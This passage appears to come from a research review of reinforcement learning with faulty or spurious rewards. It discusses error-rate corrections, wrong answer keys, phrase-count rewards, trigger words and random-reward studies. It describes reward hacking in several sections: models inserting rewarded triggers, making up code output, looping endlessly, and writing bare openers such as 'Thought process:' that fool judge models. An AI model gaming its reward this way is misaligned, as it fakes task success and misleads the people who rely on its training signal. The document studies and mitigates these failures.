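Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings on noise invalid, including those of Lv and colleagues. That is too strong for random flips. Lv and colleagues started from correct keys, so supposedly wrong keys that were actually right could not have improved their results. Zhu and Kang's better objection is that a real checker is usually a fixed program and repeats its errors. This limits how far the flip experiments apply in practice but doesn't show that they were wrong.

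Errors in ordinary data seem to do as much harm as artificial ones. Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on their 600 BIRD database questions, once with the original queries as keys and once with the 372 corrections applied. Models trained on the original keys scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a separately corrected test. This result is more relevant to practice than another mathematics run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B because the errors were made by people, the task is different and the models are much larger.

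### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a checker errs in each direction, the reward can be adjusted to compensate. Cai and colleagues propose two ways of doing this. Their backward correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the observed reward and divides by J:

corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) / J

Suppose the false-positive rate is 10% and the false-negative rate is 20%, as in the main test. Then J = 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. An observed reward of 1 becomes (1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.286, and a 0 becomes (0 − 0.1)/0.7 = −0.143. A correct response gets the higher value eight times in ten, so its average is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1, which is its true reward. A wrong response gets the higher value one time in ten, so its average is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0, also its true reward.

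Correcting the rewards makes training vary more from one step to the next. With 40% random flips, J is 0.2 and the corrected rewards are 3 and −2, so a single checking error moves the model much further.

The forward correction avoids the division and needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies a response's contribution to the update by that rate if the observed reward is 1, and by that rate minus one if it is 0. With the same numbers, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A correct response gets an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one gets 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. On average, the update therefore pushes only against wrong responses, which makes correct ones more likely because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. The false-positive rate affects only the size of this push.

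Neither correction changes the direction of the average update, because random errors only shrink it to J times the clean one. The backward correction restores its size. The forward correction leaves it at the reduced size, but uses a baseline fixed in advance instead of one that depends on the group. By Cai and colleagues' own argument, the fixed baseline makes a difference only because real training uses small batches, clipping and a penalty for moving away from the original model.

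In ordinary GRPO, neither correction has any effect because normalisation cancels it. For example, the backward correction turns observed rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 into 1.286, −0.143, −0.143 and −0.143. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation then gives 1.73 for the first and −0.58 for the others, the same as without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this normalisation and pass the corrected values directly to the update.

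With random errors at 10% and 20%, both corrections brought models close to the results of clean training. Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on the answer's layout, with 20% false positives and either 5% or 45% false negatives. Averaged over six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

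The uncorrected runs did worse than expected. J was between 0.35 and 0.75 in this test, which should slow learning without reversing it. In another run with J = 0.7, uncorrected training cut the score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%. At the same J, Rad and colleagues' model finished only about two points behind clean training. Some of the apparent benefit of the corrections may therefore come from skipping the normalisation. Cai and colleagues did not run uncorrected rewards without normalisation, which would have tested this.

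The forward correction was also tested on the errors of a real checker. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so a small language model re-examined a random tenth of the rejected responses to estimate the false-negative rate. For example, if it overturns 2 of 10 rejections sampled from 100, an estimated 20 responses were wrongly rejected. If the checker accepted another 80, the estimated false-negative rate is 20 out of 100 correct responses. Across four models, the correction raised average pass@1 by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone, but pass@8 was slightly lower for two of them.

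### Noise-corrected GRPO

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri et al.) uses the same backward correction but avoids the cancellation differently. One version uses Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The other divides by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation instead of the observed rewards' standard deviation.

The uncorrected losses of up to 30.7 points come from the Dr. GRPO runs, and the penalty for moving away from the original model helps to explain them. At the highest error rates tested, 40% false positives and 50% false negatives, J is 0.1, so the reward signal is a tenth as strong while the penalty is unchanged. Dividing the reward by J restores the balance between the two. A developer could also get much of this effect by weakening the penalty.

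The correction raised scores in every Dr. GRPO run with artificial errors, but by very different amounts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.7% with clean rewards. At error rates of 10% and 20%, it reached 59.8% without the correction and 71.0% with it. At 40% and 50%, the correction raised the score only from 35.0% to 38.5%.

El Mansouri and colleagues attribute the result above the clean score to a useful side effect of the correction, but it could also come from variation between runs. They note that the plain backward correction should mathematically change nothing in ordinary GRPO. Yet with one real reward model, the score was 72.8% with the correction and 76.5% without it. This 3.7-point gap gives an idea of how much scores can vary between runs.

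This makes the smaller gains in *Noise-corrected GRPO* hard to interpret. With real reward models instead of artificial errors, the Dr. GRPO version gained 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K, and 0.1 and 1.5 points on programming problems. The method also requires known correct answers for a fifth of the training questions to estimate a single pair of error rates for each reward model.

### Why these corrections do not repair wrong keys

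Both corrections assume the same error rate for every question. In a set with half its keys wrong, the false-negative rate is 100% on one half and zero on the other, and the algorithm has no information about which half a question is in. A forward correction with the average rate of 50% gives an accepted response a weight of 0.5 and a rejected one −0.5. On the question with the wrong key 79.737, rollout B would get 0.5 and the correct rollout A would get −0.5 every time the question came up in training.

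Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on exactly this kind of data, and gave it the true share of wrong keys. They also tested four other modifications of GRPO:

- Dr. GRPO.
- DAPO, which discards groups with identical rewards and clips increases and decreases in probability differently.
- SAPO, which replaces the fixed clipping with one that adapts to the advantage.
- TIS, which adds to DAPO a capped adjustment for differences between the model that writes the rollouts and the model in training.

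With half the keys wrong, none of the five methods beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all the tests at once, and none improved pass@k. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys. On the database questions, models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected keys, and for one model the correction was clearly worse than plain GRPO.

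The experiment may not have tested the forward correction. Zhu and Kang list settings for their mathematics runs that give every algorithm GRPO's usual way of computing advantages. If the forward weights went through its normalisation step, they cancelled out and the corrected run was the same as plain GRPO. Their description doesn't make clear whether this happened, so the argument from rollouts A and B is a better reason than the experiment to expect the correction to fail.

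### Replacing the key with the model's own answer

An algorithm must identify wrong keys before it can correct them. Yang and colleagues use the model's own answers to do this, in a method they call online label refinement. The method builds on their observation that, when half the keys were wrong, the model's most frequent answer became more accurate early in training on both correctly and wrongly keyed questions. Learning from the correctly keyed questions carried over to the others, and accuracy on the wrongly keyed questions fell behind only later.

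The method first trains for about five passes through the data with the original keys. For each question, it records the most frequent answer in each pass and the share of rollouts that gave it. It then replaces the key with the current majority answer if that share is rising by more than a set amount per pass (0.05 worked best) and the answer has been the majority most often so far. For example, if the shares over five passes are 0.375, 0.375, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.625, the fitted line rises by 0.0625 per pass, which is above the 0.05 threshold.

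The table gives the average score on the six mathematics tests for Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 24.8% before training.

| Share of wrong keys | Inactive keys | Inactive keys, refined | Active keys | Active keys, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

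Refinement helped at every rate. With half the keys wrong and active, more than 90% of the replacement keys were correct. Ignoring the keys and always using the majority answer gave 36.9%, slightly better than training on the half-wrong keys but worse than refining them. Refined training on active keys did worse with 30% of the keys wrong than with 50%, which suggests that single runs vary by a few points.

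The method fails when too few correct keys remain to get it started. With 90% active keys, the refined model ended where it had begun. Yang and colleagues' theory of the early improvement also assumes that the model is more likely to give the correct answer than the key's wrong one. Zhu and Kang's keys violate this assumption because they come from questions on which the model's majority answer was wrong. Refinement would probably keep such a key, or restore the same mistake if someone had corrected it.

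### Does the structure of an error matter more than its rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey of checkers that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. The experiments on wrong keys also show that the rate alone predicts the harm poorly. At a rate of 10%, active keys left the model 6.3 points worse off than inactive ones, and at 90% the difference was 14.5 points. A rewarded phrase is a more extreme case, because a model can learn to write it in every response.

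The evidence that wrong answer keys do more harm than random flips is weaker than the evidence that they do harm. Yang and colleagues found that active and inactive keys differed by less than 2 points at rates of 30% to 70%, while raising the share of inactive keys from 10% to 50% caused a loss of 8.4 points. In that range, the rate mattered more than the kind of wrong key. Zhu and Kang also found that the loss grew steadily with the rate when the kind of wrong key stayed the same.

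The rule also leaves out the model and the training set-up, which differ across the studies a survey compares. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, random errors with the same structure and rates (30% and 40%) lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of competition mathematics problems by 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B's by 27.4 points.

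## What happens when only reasoning phrases are rewarded?

In their second experiment, Lv and colleagues stopped checking answers and rewarded Qwen2.5-7B only for using phrases typical of step-by-step reasoning. The flip experiment had led them to suspect that wrong responses contain reasoning worth rewarding. If so, rewarding signs of reasoning might be enough to train the model.

### Forty phrases and no answer check

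Lv and colleagues looked at the outputs of a model they had already trained on clean rewards and chose 40 frequent phrases that suggest reasoning. Each phrase earns 1/40, and the total cannot exceed 1. They describe the number 40 as somewhat arbitrary and did not tune it.

Some phrases introduce a step, such as "first,", "next,", "I need to" and "let me first". Many are connectives, such as "thus", "because we" and "as a result". Others express doubt or failure, such as "wait", "let me check", "try again" and "doesn't work". One entry in the paper's printed code is misspelt as "makes sence", so it can hardly ever match.

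Here is an invented response to the sum 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756:

> First, I need to subtract 993.538 from 332.419, which gives −661.119. Next, I need to add 740.756, which gives 79.637. Wait, let me check the subtraction. It was right. Therefore, the answer is 79.637.

The response contains "first,", "next,", "wait", "let me check" and "therefore" once each and "I need to" twice. The paper's text describes a reward of 0.025 each time a phrase appears, which gives 7 × 0.025 = 0.175. The printed code only checks whether each phrase appears, which gives 6 × 0.025 = 0.15. A response with the same wording but a wrong final number would get the same reward.

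The code also subtracts a repetition penalty, equal to the number of distinct 20-word sequences that occur more than once divided by the total number of 20-word sequences. The invented response has no such repeats. A response that consists of a 200-word passage written twice loses 181/381 = 0.475, which equals the reward for 19 phrases.

However, the penalty hardly affects short loops. If a model repeats "we know that" a hundred times, the 300 words contain 281 sequences of 20 words, only three of them different, so the penalty is 3/281, or about 0.01. This response would earn 0.99 if every appearance of a phrase were rewarded, but about 0.014 if each phrase counted only once. Qwen2.5-7B did not end up in such a loop, which fits the printed code better than the description in the text.

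### A peak of 70%, then a decline

The rest of the set-up was the same as in the flip experiments. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 70.21%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. Its peaks on AIME 2024 and GPQA were also close to those with clean rewards. Qwen2.5-3B came close to its peak with clean rewards too. On AIME, the phrase reward gave it the highest peak of any reward, but its scores there fluctuated too widely for this to mean much.

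The 7B model's scores then declined. Lv and colleagues read its outputs and found that it would solve a problem in a few steps, go back over its earlier thoughts, and repeat this until it reached the length limit. In one example it found the correct option, A, but kept thinking and never gave a final answer. The model used a different angle and different words on each pass, so the repetition penalty did not apply.

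This outcome is unsurprising because no part of the reward depends on finishing. Rollout D, which never reaches an answer, gets four times the reward of rollout A, which is correct. Six of the 40 phrases, such as "not working" and "not correct", also describe a failed attempt. A response that is right the first time would rarely need these phrases, so false starts tend to increase the reward.

### Did the phrases carry information about correct answers?

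Lv and colleagues call the result direct evidence that models do not need much new knowledge during reinforcement learning. They argue that the phrase reward does not check correctness, so the model must have learned in pretraining most of what it used to solve the problems. Much of this argument is convincing, because a model could not learn how to solve competition problems from a list of 40 phrases that contains no mathematics.

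But the list of phrases did bring information about correctness into the experiment. The phrases came from a model trained on correct answers, and that training had favoured ways of writing that lead to them. Lv and colleagues note that the same phrases are frequent in models trained on noisier rewards, but at flip rates below 50% those rewards also favoured correct answers.

The 70.21% figure is the peak of a fluctuating curve, and finding that peak required scoring the model against the correct answers. A developer with only the phrase reward would not know when to stop training, and a longer run would end with a model that no longer finishes its responses.

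The run with 50% flips serves as a control for the phrase reward. It used the same algorithm, model and questions, but its reward carried no information, and the model did not learn. The phrase reward therefore had an effect in this set-up that the random reward did not. The comparison is imperfect because flips also push the model hard in random directions, which a phrase count does not.

Lv and colleagues do not report two controls that would be more informative. The first would choose the phrases in the same way from the untrained model's outputs. If that list worked as well, the origin of the phrases would not matter. The second would reward irrelevant phrases that are equally common at the start. If the score still rose to about 70%, the gain would have little to do with reasoning phrases.

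### Adding one rewarded word to a correct checker

Egashira and colleagues did reward models for using phrases drawn from an untrained model's outputs, though for a different purpose. Their checker gave a 1 to any response that had a correct answer or contained a chosen phrase. Because correct answers were still rewarded, the experiments measure how much harm a rewarded phrase does, and cannot show whether it could replace the answer check.

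They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums like the example here, for 500 steps with four rollouts per question. The table gives the results on 500 new sums, in percent.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@1 | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@16 | OLMo3-7B, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6 | 86.2 | 16.2 |
| Correct | 85.6 | 91.0 | 93.5 |
| Also accepts anything with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 90.0 | 54.3 |
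| Also accepts anything with "python" | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Also accepts answers within 10% of the key | 69.2 | 87.4 | 54.3 |

When "python" was the rewarded phrase, Qwen3-1.7B ended up solving 0.6% of problems, far below both its untrained score and the 85.6% it reached with a correct checker. Giving it sixteen attempts per problem no longer helped. When the phrase was "Certainly", it ended well above its untrained score but 21 points below the run with a correct checker. The untrained model already solves 53.3% when its tokens are sampled less randomly, so the table may overstate how much the model learned from the "Certainly" reward.

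The models inserted the trigger and also changed the rest of the response. When the trigger was "Certainly", they opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. When it was "python", they wrote code and made up its output, such as the −33.054 in rollout C.

In both cases, training stalled when nearly every response contained the trigger, because all four rollouts to a question then got the same reward. The outcome depended on how well the model could calculate by that point. A model can still calculate while saying "Certainly", but not while guessing the output of code. Shao and colleagues also rewarded the word "python", but in mathematics training with models that often reach correct answers through code.

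### How common the pattern is and whether it goes with correct answers

To predict which triggers do harm, Egashira and colleagues define a conditional advantage. They compute the advantage of every response from the true rewards and average it over the responses that contain the trigger. Among rollouts A to D, only C contains "python", so the conditional advantage of "python" is C's advantage, −0.58. If A and B both contained "let me check", the conditional advantage of that phrase would be (1.73 − 0.58) / 2 = 0.58. A positive value means responses with the phrase are correct more often than average.

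The researchers sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained OLMo3-7B and listed the three-word phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of the responses. Removing phrases with symbols or numbers left 149, of which 30 had a positive conditional advantage. They trained one model for each of those 30 and for about a quarter of the other 119. The table shows four examples. The final reward is the share of correct answers at the end of training. Training with a correct checker gave a final reward of about 0.9.

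| Phrase | Share of untrained responses | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Rewarding a phrase with a positive conditional advantage made both the phrase and correct answers more frequent, whether or not the phrase was common, until the model stopped improving. One such phrase is "to the result", which is part of a natural description of an addition. Rewarding a phrase with a negative conditional advantage did great harm if the phrase was common and almost none if it was rare. The model rewarded for "reason step by", a phrase from the prompt, ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

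Rare and harmful phrases disappear because the false reward, which favours any response with the phrase, competes with the reward for correct answers, which favours the features of correct responses. If a phrase occurs in 5.9% of responses, only about 22% of groups of four contain it, so the false reward rarely has any effect while the model is quickly getting better at the sums. A phrase that occurs in 12.8% of responses appears in 42% of groups.

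Gupta and Joshi summarise the finding as a drop in accuracy that follows the product of a phrase's frequency and its conditional advantage. The four examples do not fit a simple product. The product for "reason step by" (−0.017) is only about twice that for "let me verify" (−0.008), yet rewarding the first phrase destroyed the model and rewarding the second did no visible harm. The outcome looks more like a competition between two results, in which the model either keeps its accuracy or collapses. Egashira and colleagues trained only one model per phrase, so the exact boundary between these results is unknown.

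The same two factors explain why the harm depends on the model. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" in training, so the false reward never occurred and the model learned as if the checker were correct. With "Certainly", it stopped improving at a much lower level than the base models. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it already gave many correct answers without the word, so the word was not associated with correctness.

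They also varied how often the trigger earned a false reward. When "python" earned one only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen's score began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger. A response with made-up code output is rewarded about as often as the trigger works, while any other response is rewarded as often as it is correct. So once the model solves more than half of the sums by ordinary calculation, a trigger that works half the time earns less reward than calculating.

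### Patterns in the answer, and patterns that lose a reward

A checker can also mistakenly reward patterns other than words. When it accepted any answer within 10% of the true value, both models learned to give approximate answers and stopped improving. Accepting only answers that were too high, or only ones that were too low, let through half as many wrong answers but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. The initial error rate would have predicted the opposite. Egashira and colleagues suspect that the models learned to overestimate or underestimate.

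A checker does less damage when it wrongly rejects responses that share a pattern. In one test, the checker rejected all responses in English, so nearly every correct answer got a 0 at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the sums, but later than with a correct checker. Getting past the language check was not enough to earn a reward, because the answer still had to be correct.

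### A judge that accepts opening words

The triggers in these experiments were artificial, but a similar error occurs in real judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged whether each response matched a reference answer. The model in training ended up writing responses of fewer than 30 tokens that consisted of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge accepted them although they contained no answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94.26% of the outputs became "Thought Process:".

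Zhao and colleagues tested how common this weakness is by giving a range of judge models ten empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and several opening phrases, on five sets of questions. On average, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted them 66.8% of the time and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 80.6%. GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%, though Claude accepted a blank space as an answer to 57.7% of the questions from a competition mathematics set.

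The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted "Thought process:" between 67% and 91% of the time, depending on the question set. A model that solves a smaller share of the problems earns more reward by writing this opener than by attempting a solution. The model can also find the opener easily, because many ordinary responses begin with such words. "Certainly" introduced a calculation, but the judge accepted "Thought process:" on its own, so the model could leave out the rest.

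Even with a weak judge, training does not always collapse. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which five of ten runs with another judge collapsed, mostly to empty responses and within about 170 steps. The runs differed only in their random seed, so whether the model finds the trigger early seems to depend partly on chance.

Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference, cut the average acceptance rate of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 87.6% to zero on school word problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended questions. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts was unreliable, and raised the rate on the word problems to 95.5%. Zhao and colleagues had more success with training. They kept only the first sentence of each of 20,000 solutions, labelled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. Judges trained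 on this mixture accepted the ten empty responses less than 1% of the time, although none of these responses had been in the training data.

### Why the phrase reward helped at first

Lv and colleagues' phrases came from a model that solved problems well, so responses that contained them were probably correct more often than average early in training. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B that writes "first," and "therefore" is more likely to be working through the problem to an answer. This would give the phrases a positive conditional advantage, although no one has measured it. Phrases of this type do not always have a positive advantage, since "let me verify" went with worse answers in the untrained OLMo3-7B.

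A conditional advantage can also change as the model changes. A few reasoning phrases indicate that a response proceeds in steps, but a response with thirty of them is likely to run out of space. The model earns the full reward for "Certainly" by writing it once and gains nothing by repeating it. The phrase reward, however, keeps rising until all 40 phrases are present. With no answer check to counteract it, this reward kept pushing the model toward longer responses after they had stopped leading to correct answers.

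### Adding phrases to a weak reward model

In their fourth experiment, Lv and colleagues again used the open-ended requests of HelpSteer3 and the reward models with accuracies of 65% and 85%, which score only the final response. Only when the score was below 0.5, they added 0.1 times the phrase reward of the model's thinking. For example, if a response scores 0.42 and its thinking contains eight of the phrases, the phrase reward is 0.2 and the corrected score is 0.44.

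The addition is meant to raise the scores of good responses that the reward model underrates. Bad responses with many reasoning phrases also get it, which Lv and colleagues accept because they consider the reasoning in those responses valuable. They did not lower the scores of overrated responses that lack the phrases, because that might have given the phrases too much weight and brought back the endless thinking.

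With the correction, the model trained with the 65% reward model lost to the one trained with the uncorrected 85% reward model by a net 8%, down from 25%. The corrected reward models also produced better language models than the uncorrected ones, by a net win of up to 30%, and the 85% reward model improved as well. GPT-4o and the graduate students judged the responses as before. With 200 requests, sampling error can shift a net win by up to about 14 points in either direction, so the 30% is a clear difference, but the narrowing from 25% to 8% is less certain.

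The effect on Qwen2.5-3B was more striking. Its responses first grew longer and then shrank to a few tokens with the original reward models, but it kept reasoning with the corrected ones. The reward model is not given the thinking, so the phrase reward was the only direct incentive to think. A small bonus for any thinking of reasonable length might have worked equally well, but Lv and colleagues did not test one.

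The size of the correction is puzzling. Most responses would gain a few hundredths, while the 65% reward model's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.26. Response length rose sharply when Lv and colleagues multiplied the phrase reward by 0.1, but when they multiplied it by 1, length hardly differed from training without the correction. They don't explain why the smaller bonus had the larger effect.

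### Counting lines of thinking

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, used an automated search to choose the pattern. The language model Kimi K2 wrote ten reward functions in each of five rounds, and before each new round they showed it the ranking of all earlier functions. For each function, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 500 steps on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, and tested it on the 1,319 test questions.

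The best single reward function counts the non-empty lines in the model's thinking. It gives 3 points for three or more lines, 2 for two, 1 for one and −1 if the thinking is missing. The second best checks whether the thinking contains arithmetic. Neither checks the answer, but Ahmadi and colleagues always added the new function to three fixed rewards, two for format and one for the answer. A well-formatted response with one line of thinking and the correct answer gets 5 points for format, 3 for the answer and 1 for the line count, a total of 9. One with three lines and a wrong answer gets 5 for format, −1.5 for the answer and 3 for the line count, a total of 6.5. So the line count can influence the model without outweighing the answer.

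Adding the line count raised accuracy from 43.8% to 64.9%. The paper ranks the functions by F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, which rose from 0.609 to 0.787. As defined there, F1 depends only on accuracy. Choosing the best of 50 functions on the same questions used to report the result inflates it somewhat, but a gain of 21 points is too large to come from selection alone.

A low baseline may explain more of it. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, the smaller Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.7% on this test with clean rewards. The three fixed rewards may have left the 3B model short of what it could already do, and the line count may have mainly helped it use the required layout. Ahmadi and colleagues found that reading the answers more leniently raised the scores of their best combinations by only 1 to 2 points, but raised one weaker combination's score by 9.

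They also checked whether the model was padding its thinking to collect the 3 points. It wrote an average of 6.47 lines in correct responses and 5.51 in wrong ones, and the correct ones contained more arithmetic. They conclude that the model was not adding empty lines. But the reward function ignores empty lines, so adding them would not have earned points. Comparing correct with wrong responses also cannot show whether the reward changed the number of lines.

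Training failed with three of the 50 functions, whose F1 values correspond to accuracies between 3% and 9%, even though the answer check was active throughout. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute this to large penalties that applied whether or not the answer was correct. When they combined five randomly chosen functions, the five included one of these three, and accuracy fell to 2.4%. Adding an answer check to the reward therefore doesn't protect training if another term is large enough to outweigh it.

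### Using a correct checker some of the time

A correct checker is sometimes too expensive to use on every response. Egashira and colleagues tested using one at only some training steps and the faulty checker at the others. For the errors that had made training stall, using the correct checker at one step in ten brought the model most of the way back to clean results. For "python", one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the correct checker at every second step.

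In most of these runs the trigger still spread to nearly every response. The model learned to write it alongside correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so from that point the model learned only from the steps with the correct checker.

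## Can random or deliberately wrong rewards raise test scores?

The phrases that Lv and colleagues rewarded came from a model that had learned from correct answers, so rewarding them still indirectly favored text that resembled good solutions. *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, tested rewards that did not. One was assigned at random and another went only to wrong answers, yet both raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by more than 20 points. The paper came out in June 2025. Shao and colleagues revised it in February 2026 for ICML, a machine learning conference, adding to the abstract that gains from random rewards do not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

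### Five rewards on one model

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using 64 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. They compared five rewards: a match with the true answer, a match with the majority vote of 64 samples, a filled answer box (format only), a fair coin toss, and a match with the model's most frequent wrong answer. The model's standard prompt already asks for the box, so the format-only reward encourages the model to follow its prompt. The wrong-answer run used only questions on which the majority vote was wrong, so its questions were harder for this model than those in the other runs.

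The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Reward | Gain after 150 steps | Gain after 300 steps | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 28.8 | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | 27.0 | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| Wrong answers | 24.2 | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Coin toss | 15.6 | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Format only | 22.0 | 13.8 | 63.2% |

The coin-toss reward improved the model slowly and was still doing so after step 150, while the model with the format-only reward lost about 8 points in the second half of training. Which reward looks better therefore depends on when training stops. Nathan Lambert, one of the authors, gave earlier figures in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a May 2025 post in the Interconnects newsletter. The format-only reward was ahead in those figures, with a gain of 19.8 points against 15.8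 for the coin toss.

Training on true answers raised the model's score 29.1 points above the untrained model's, but only 7.7 points above the score from coin-toss rewards. Researchers who compared only with the untrained model would credit the answer key with all 29.1 points, so Shao and colleagues recommend running spurious rewards as a control whenever a new training method is tested. They also trained the model on a single question with its correct answer, a method from earlier work, which raised its score by 26.0 points.

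The coin-toss reward is the oddest case because, as Lambert notes, it is the only one of these rewards that does not depend on what the model writes. Changing the probability of a reward to 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 affected how fast the model learned, but it still gained 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, about one of the 1,024 responses in a step gets a reward. When the probability was zero, every advantage was zero and the model did not change. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to the clipping in GRPO, but *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation.

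### The same rewards on other models

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine more models. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved under every reward, though the coin-toss reward took more than 100 steps to have an effect. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B improved clearly under every reward, even the one for wrong answers, except the coin toss.

Outside the Qwen family, most of the weak and spurious rewards left scores unchanged or lowered them. OLMo-2-7B improved substantially only with true answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved with true answers and with the majority vote, the two rewards that carry information about correctness. The most surprising result, a clear gain from random rewards, appeared in two of the ten models, and those two share the same mathematical pretraining data.

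The researchers also tried two published methods that need little supervision: training on a single question, and test-time reinforcement learning, which treats the model's current majority answers to the test questions as correct. Both again worked on Qwen models and, with few exceptions, failed on the others. The researchers did not tune the methods for each model, which weakens the evidence from these failures. Their single-question run brought Qwen2.5-7B to 54.8% on MATH-500, while a model released by that method's developers reached 71.2%.

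Qwen2.5 models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning barely improved under any reward, including one based on the true answers. Shao and colleagues suggest that the earlier training had already used up the available gains.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* shows that random rewards can also raise accuracy outside the Qwen family. The experiments use newly generated school arithmetic problems and start from copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in pretraining. The earliest copies barely improved even with rewards for correct answers. Later ones improved with those rewards but hardly at all with random ones. Once mid-training had begun, a final stage of pretraining on curated and task-focused text, some runs with random rewards reached high accuracy.

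The OLMo-2-7B that Shao and colleagues used had also been through mid-training, so mid-training alone does not guarantee a gain. School arithmetic is also an easier test than competition problems. Results vary widely between runs, and the high accuracies come from the best of many, while a typical run gained much less.

### A test newer than the models

On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points when rewarded for correct answers, 10.3 with the format-only reward, and 10.2 with either the coin-toss reward or the reward for wrong answers. On AIME 2025, whose questions came out after all ten models were released, rewarding correct answers clearly worked best, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

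On such a small test, a gain of 10.2 points means about three more correct answers, and 4.5 means slightly more than one. Shao and colleagues say differences below about 2 points may be meaningless. Even with that uncertainty, the gains from spurious rewards were less than half as large on the 2025 questions as on the 2024 ones.

They suspect that the newer questions are less similar to what Qwen learned in pretraining, so a reward that only draws out existing knowledge has less to draw out. Alternatively, older questions may have leaked into the pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains of a later model, Qwen3-8B, under wrong-answer rewards to such leakage. Either way, the scores on older tests overstate what the spurious rewards achieved.

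A random-reward control in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) produced no such gains on old or new questions. The model already scored 72.2% on MATH-500 before training. After 100 steps, it scored 72.8% with random rewards and 76.9% with the answer key. Repeated measurements on MATH-500 differed by about one point, so the 0.6-point change with random rewards is within measurement noise. On AIME 2025, the model went from 9.4% to 8.5% with random rewards and to 13.1% with the answer key.

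That model started above the 70.8% that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached after 300 steps of training on coin-toss rewards. A random reward may therefore help mainly when the starting score is unusually low for the model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu have criticised the starting scores in *Spurious Rewards* and similar papers. The comparison is not exact, since 100 steps may be too few for a reward that works slowly.

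### Writing Python without running it

To explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B responded to almost any reward, Shao and colleagues looked for habits the model had before training that other models lacked. Python code appeared in 65% of its responses to MATH-500, although the model could not run it. The model writes a program and then predicts its output. They call this code reasoning and identify it by the word "python" in the response.

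In one example, the model had to find the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3). It wrote a short program, gave the program's output as 10.816653826391969, which is almost exactly right, and then simplified √117 to 3√13 by hand. In another, it wrote a program to convert 999 to base six and predicted the output 4323, but the correct answer is 4343.

In the distance problem, the model could have reached 3√13 without the program. The word "python" therefore appears both in responses that depend on a guessed output and in responses where the code only accompanies an ordinary calculation.

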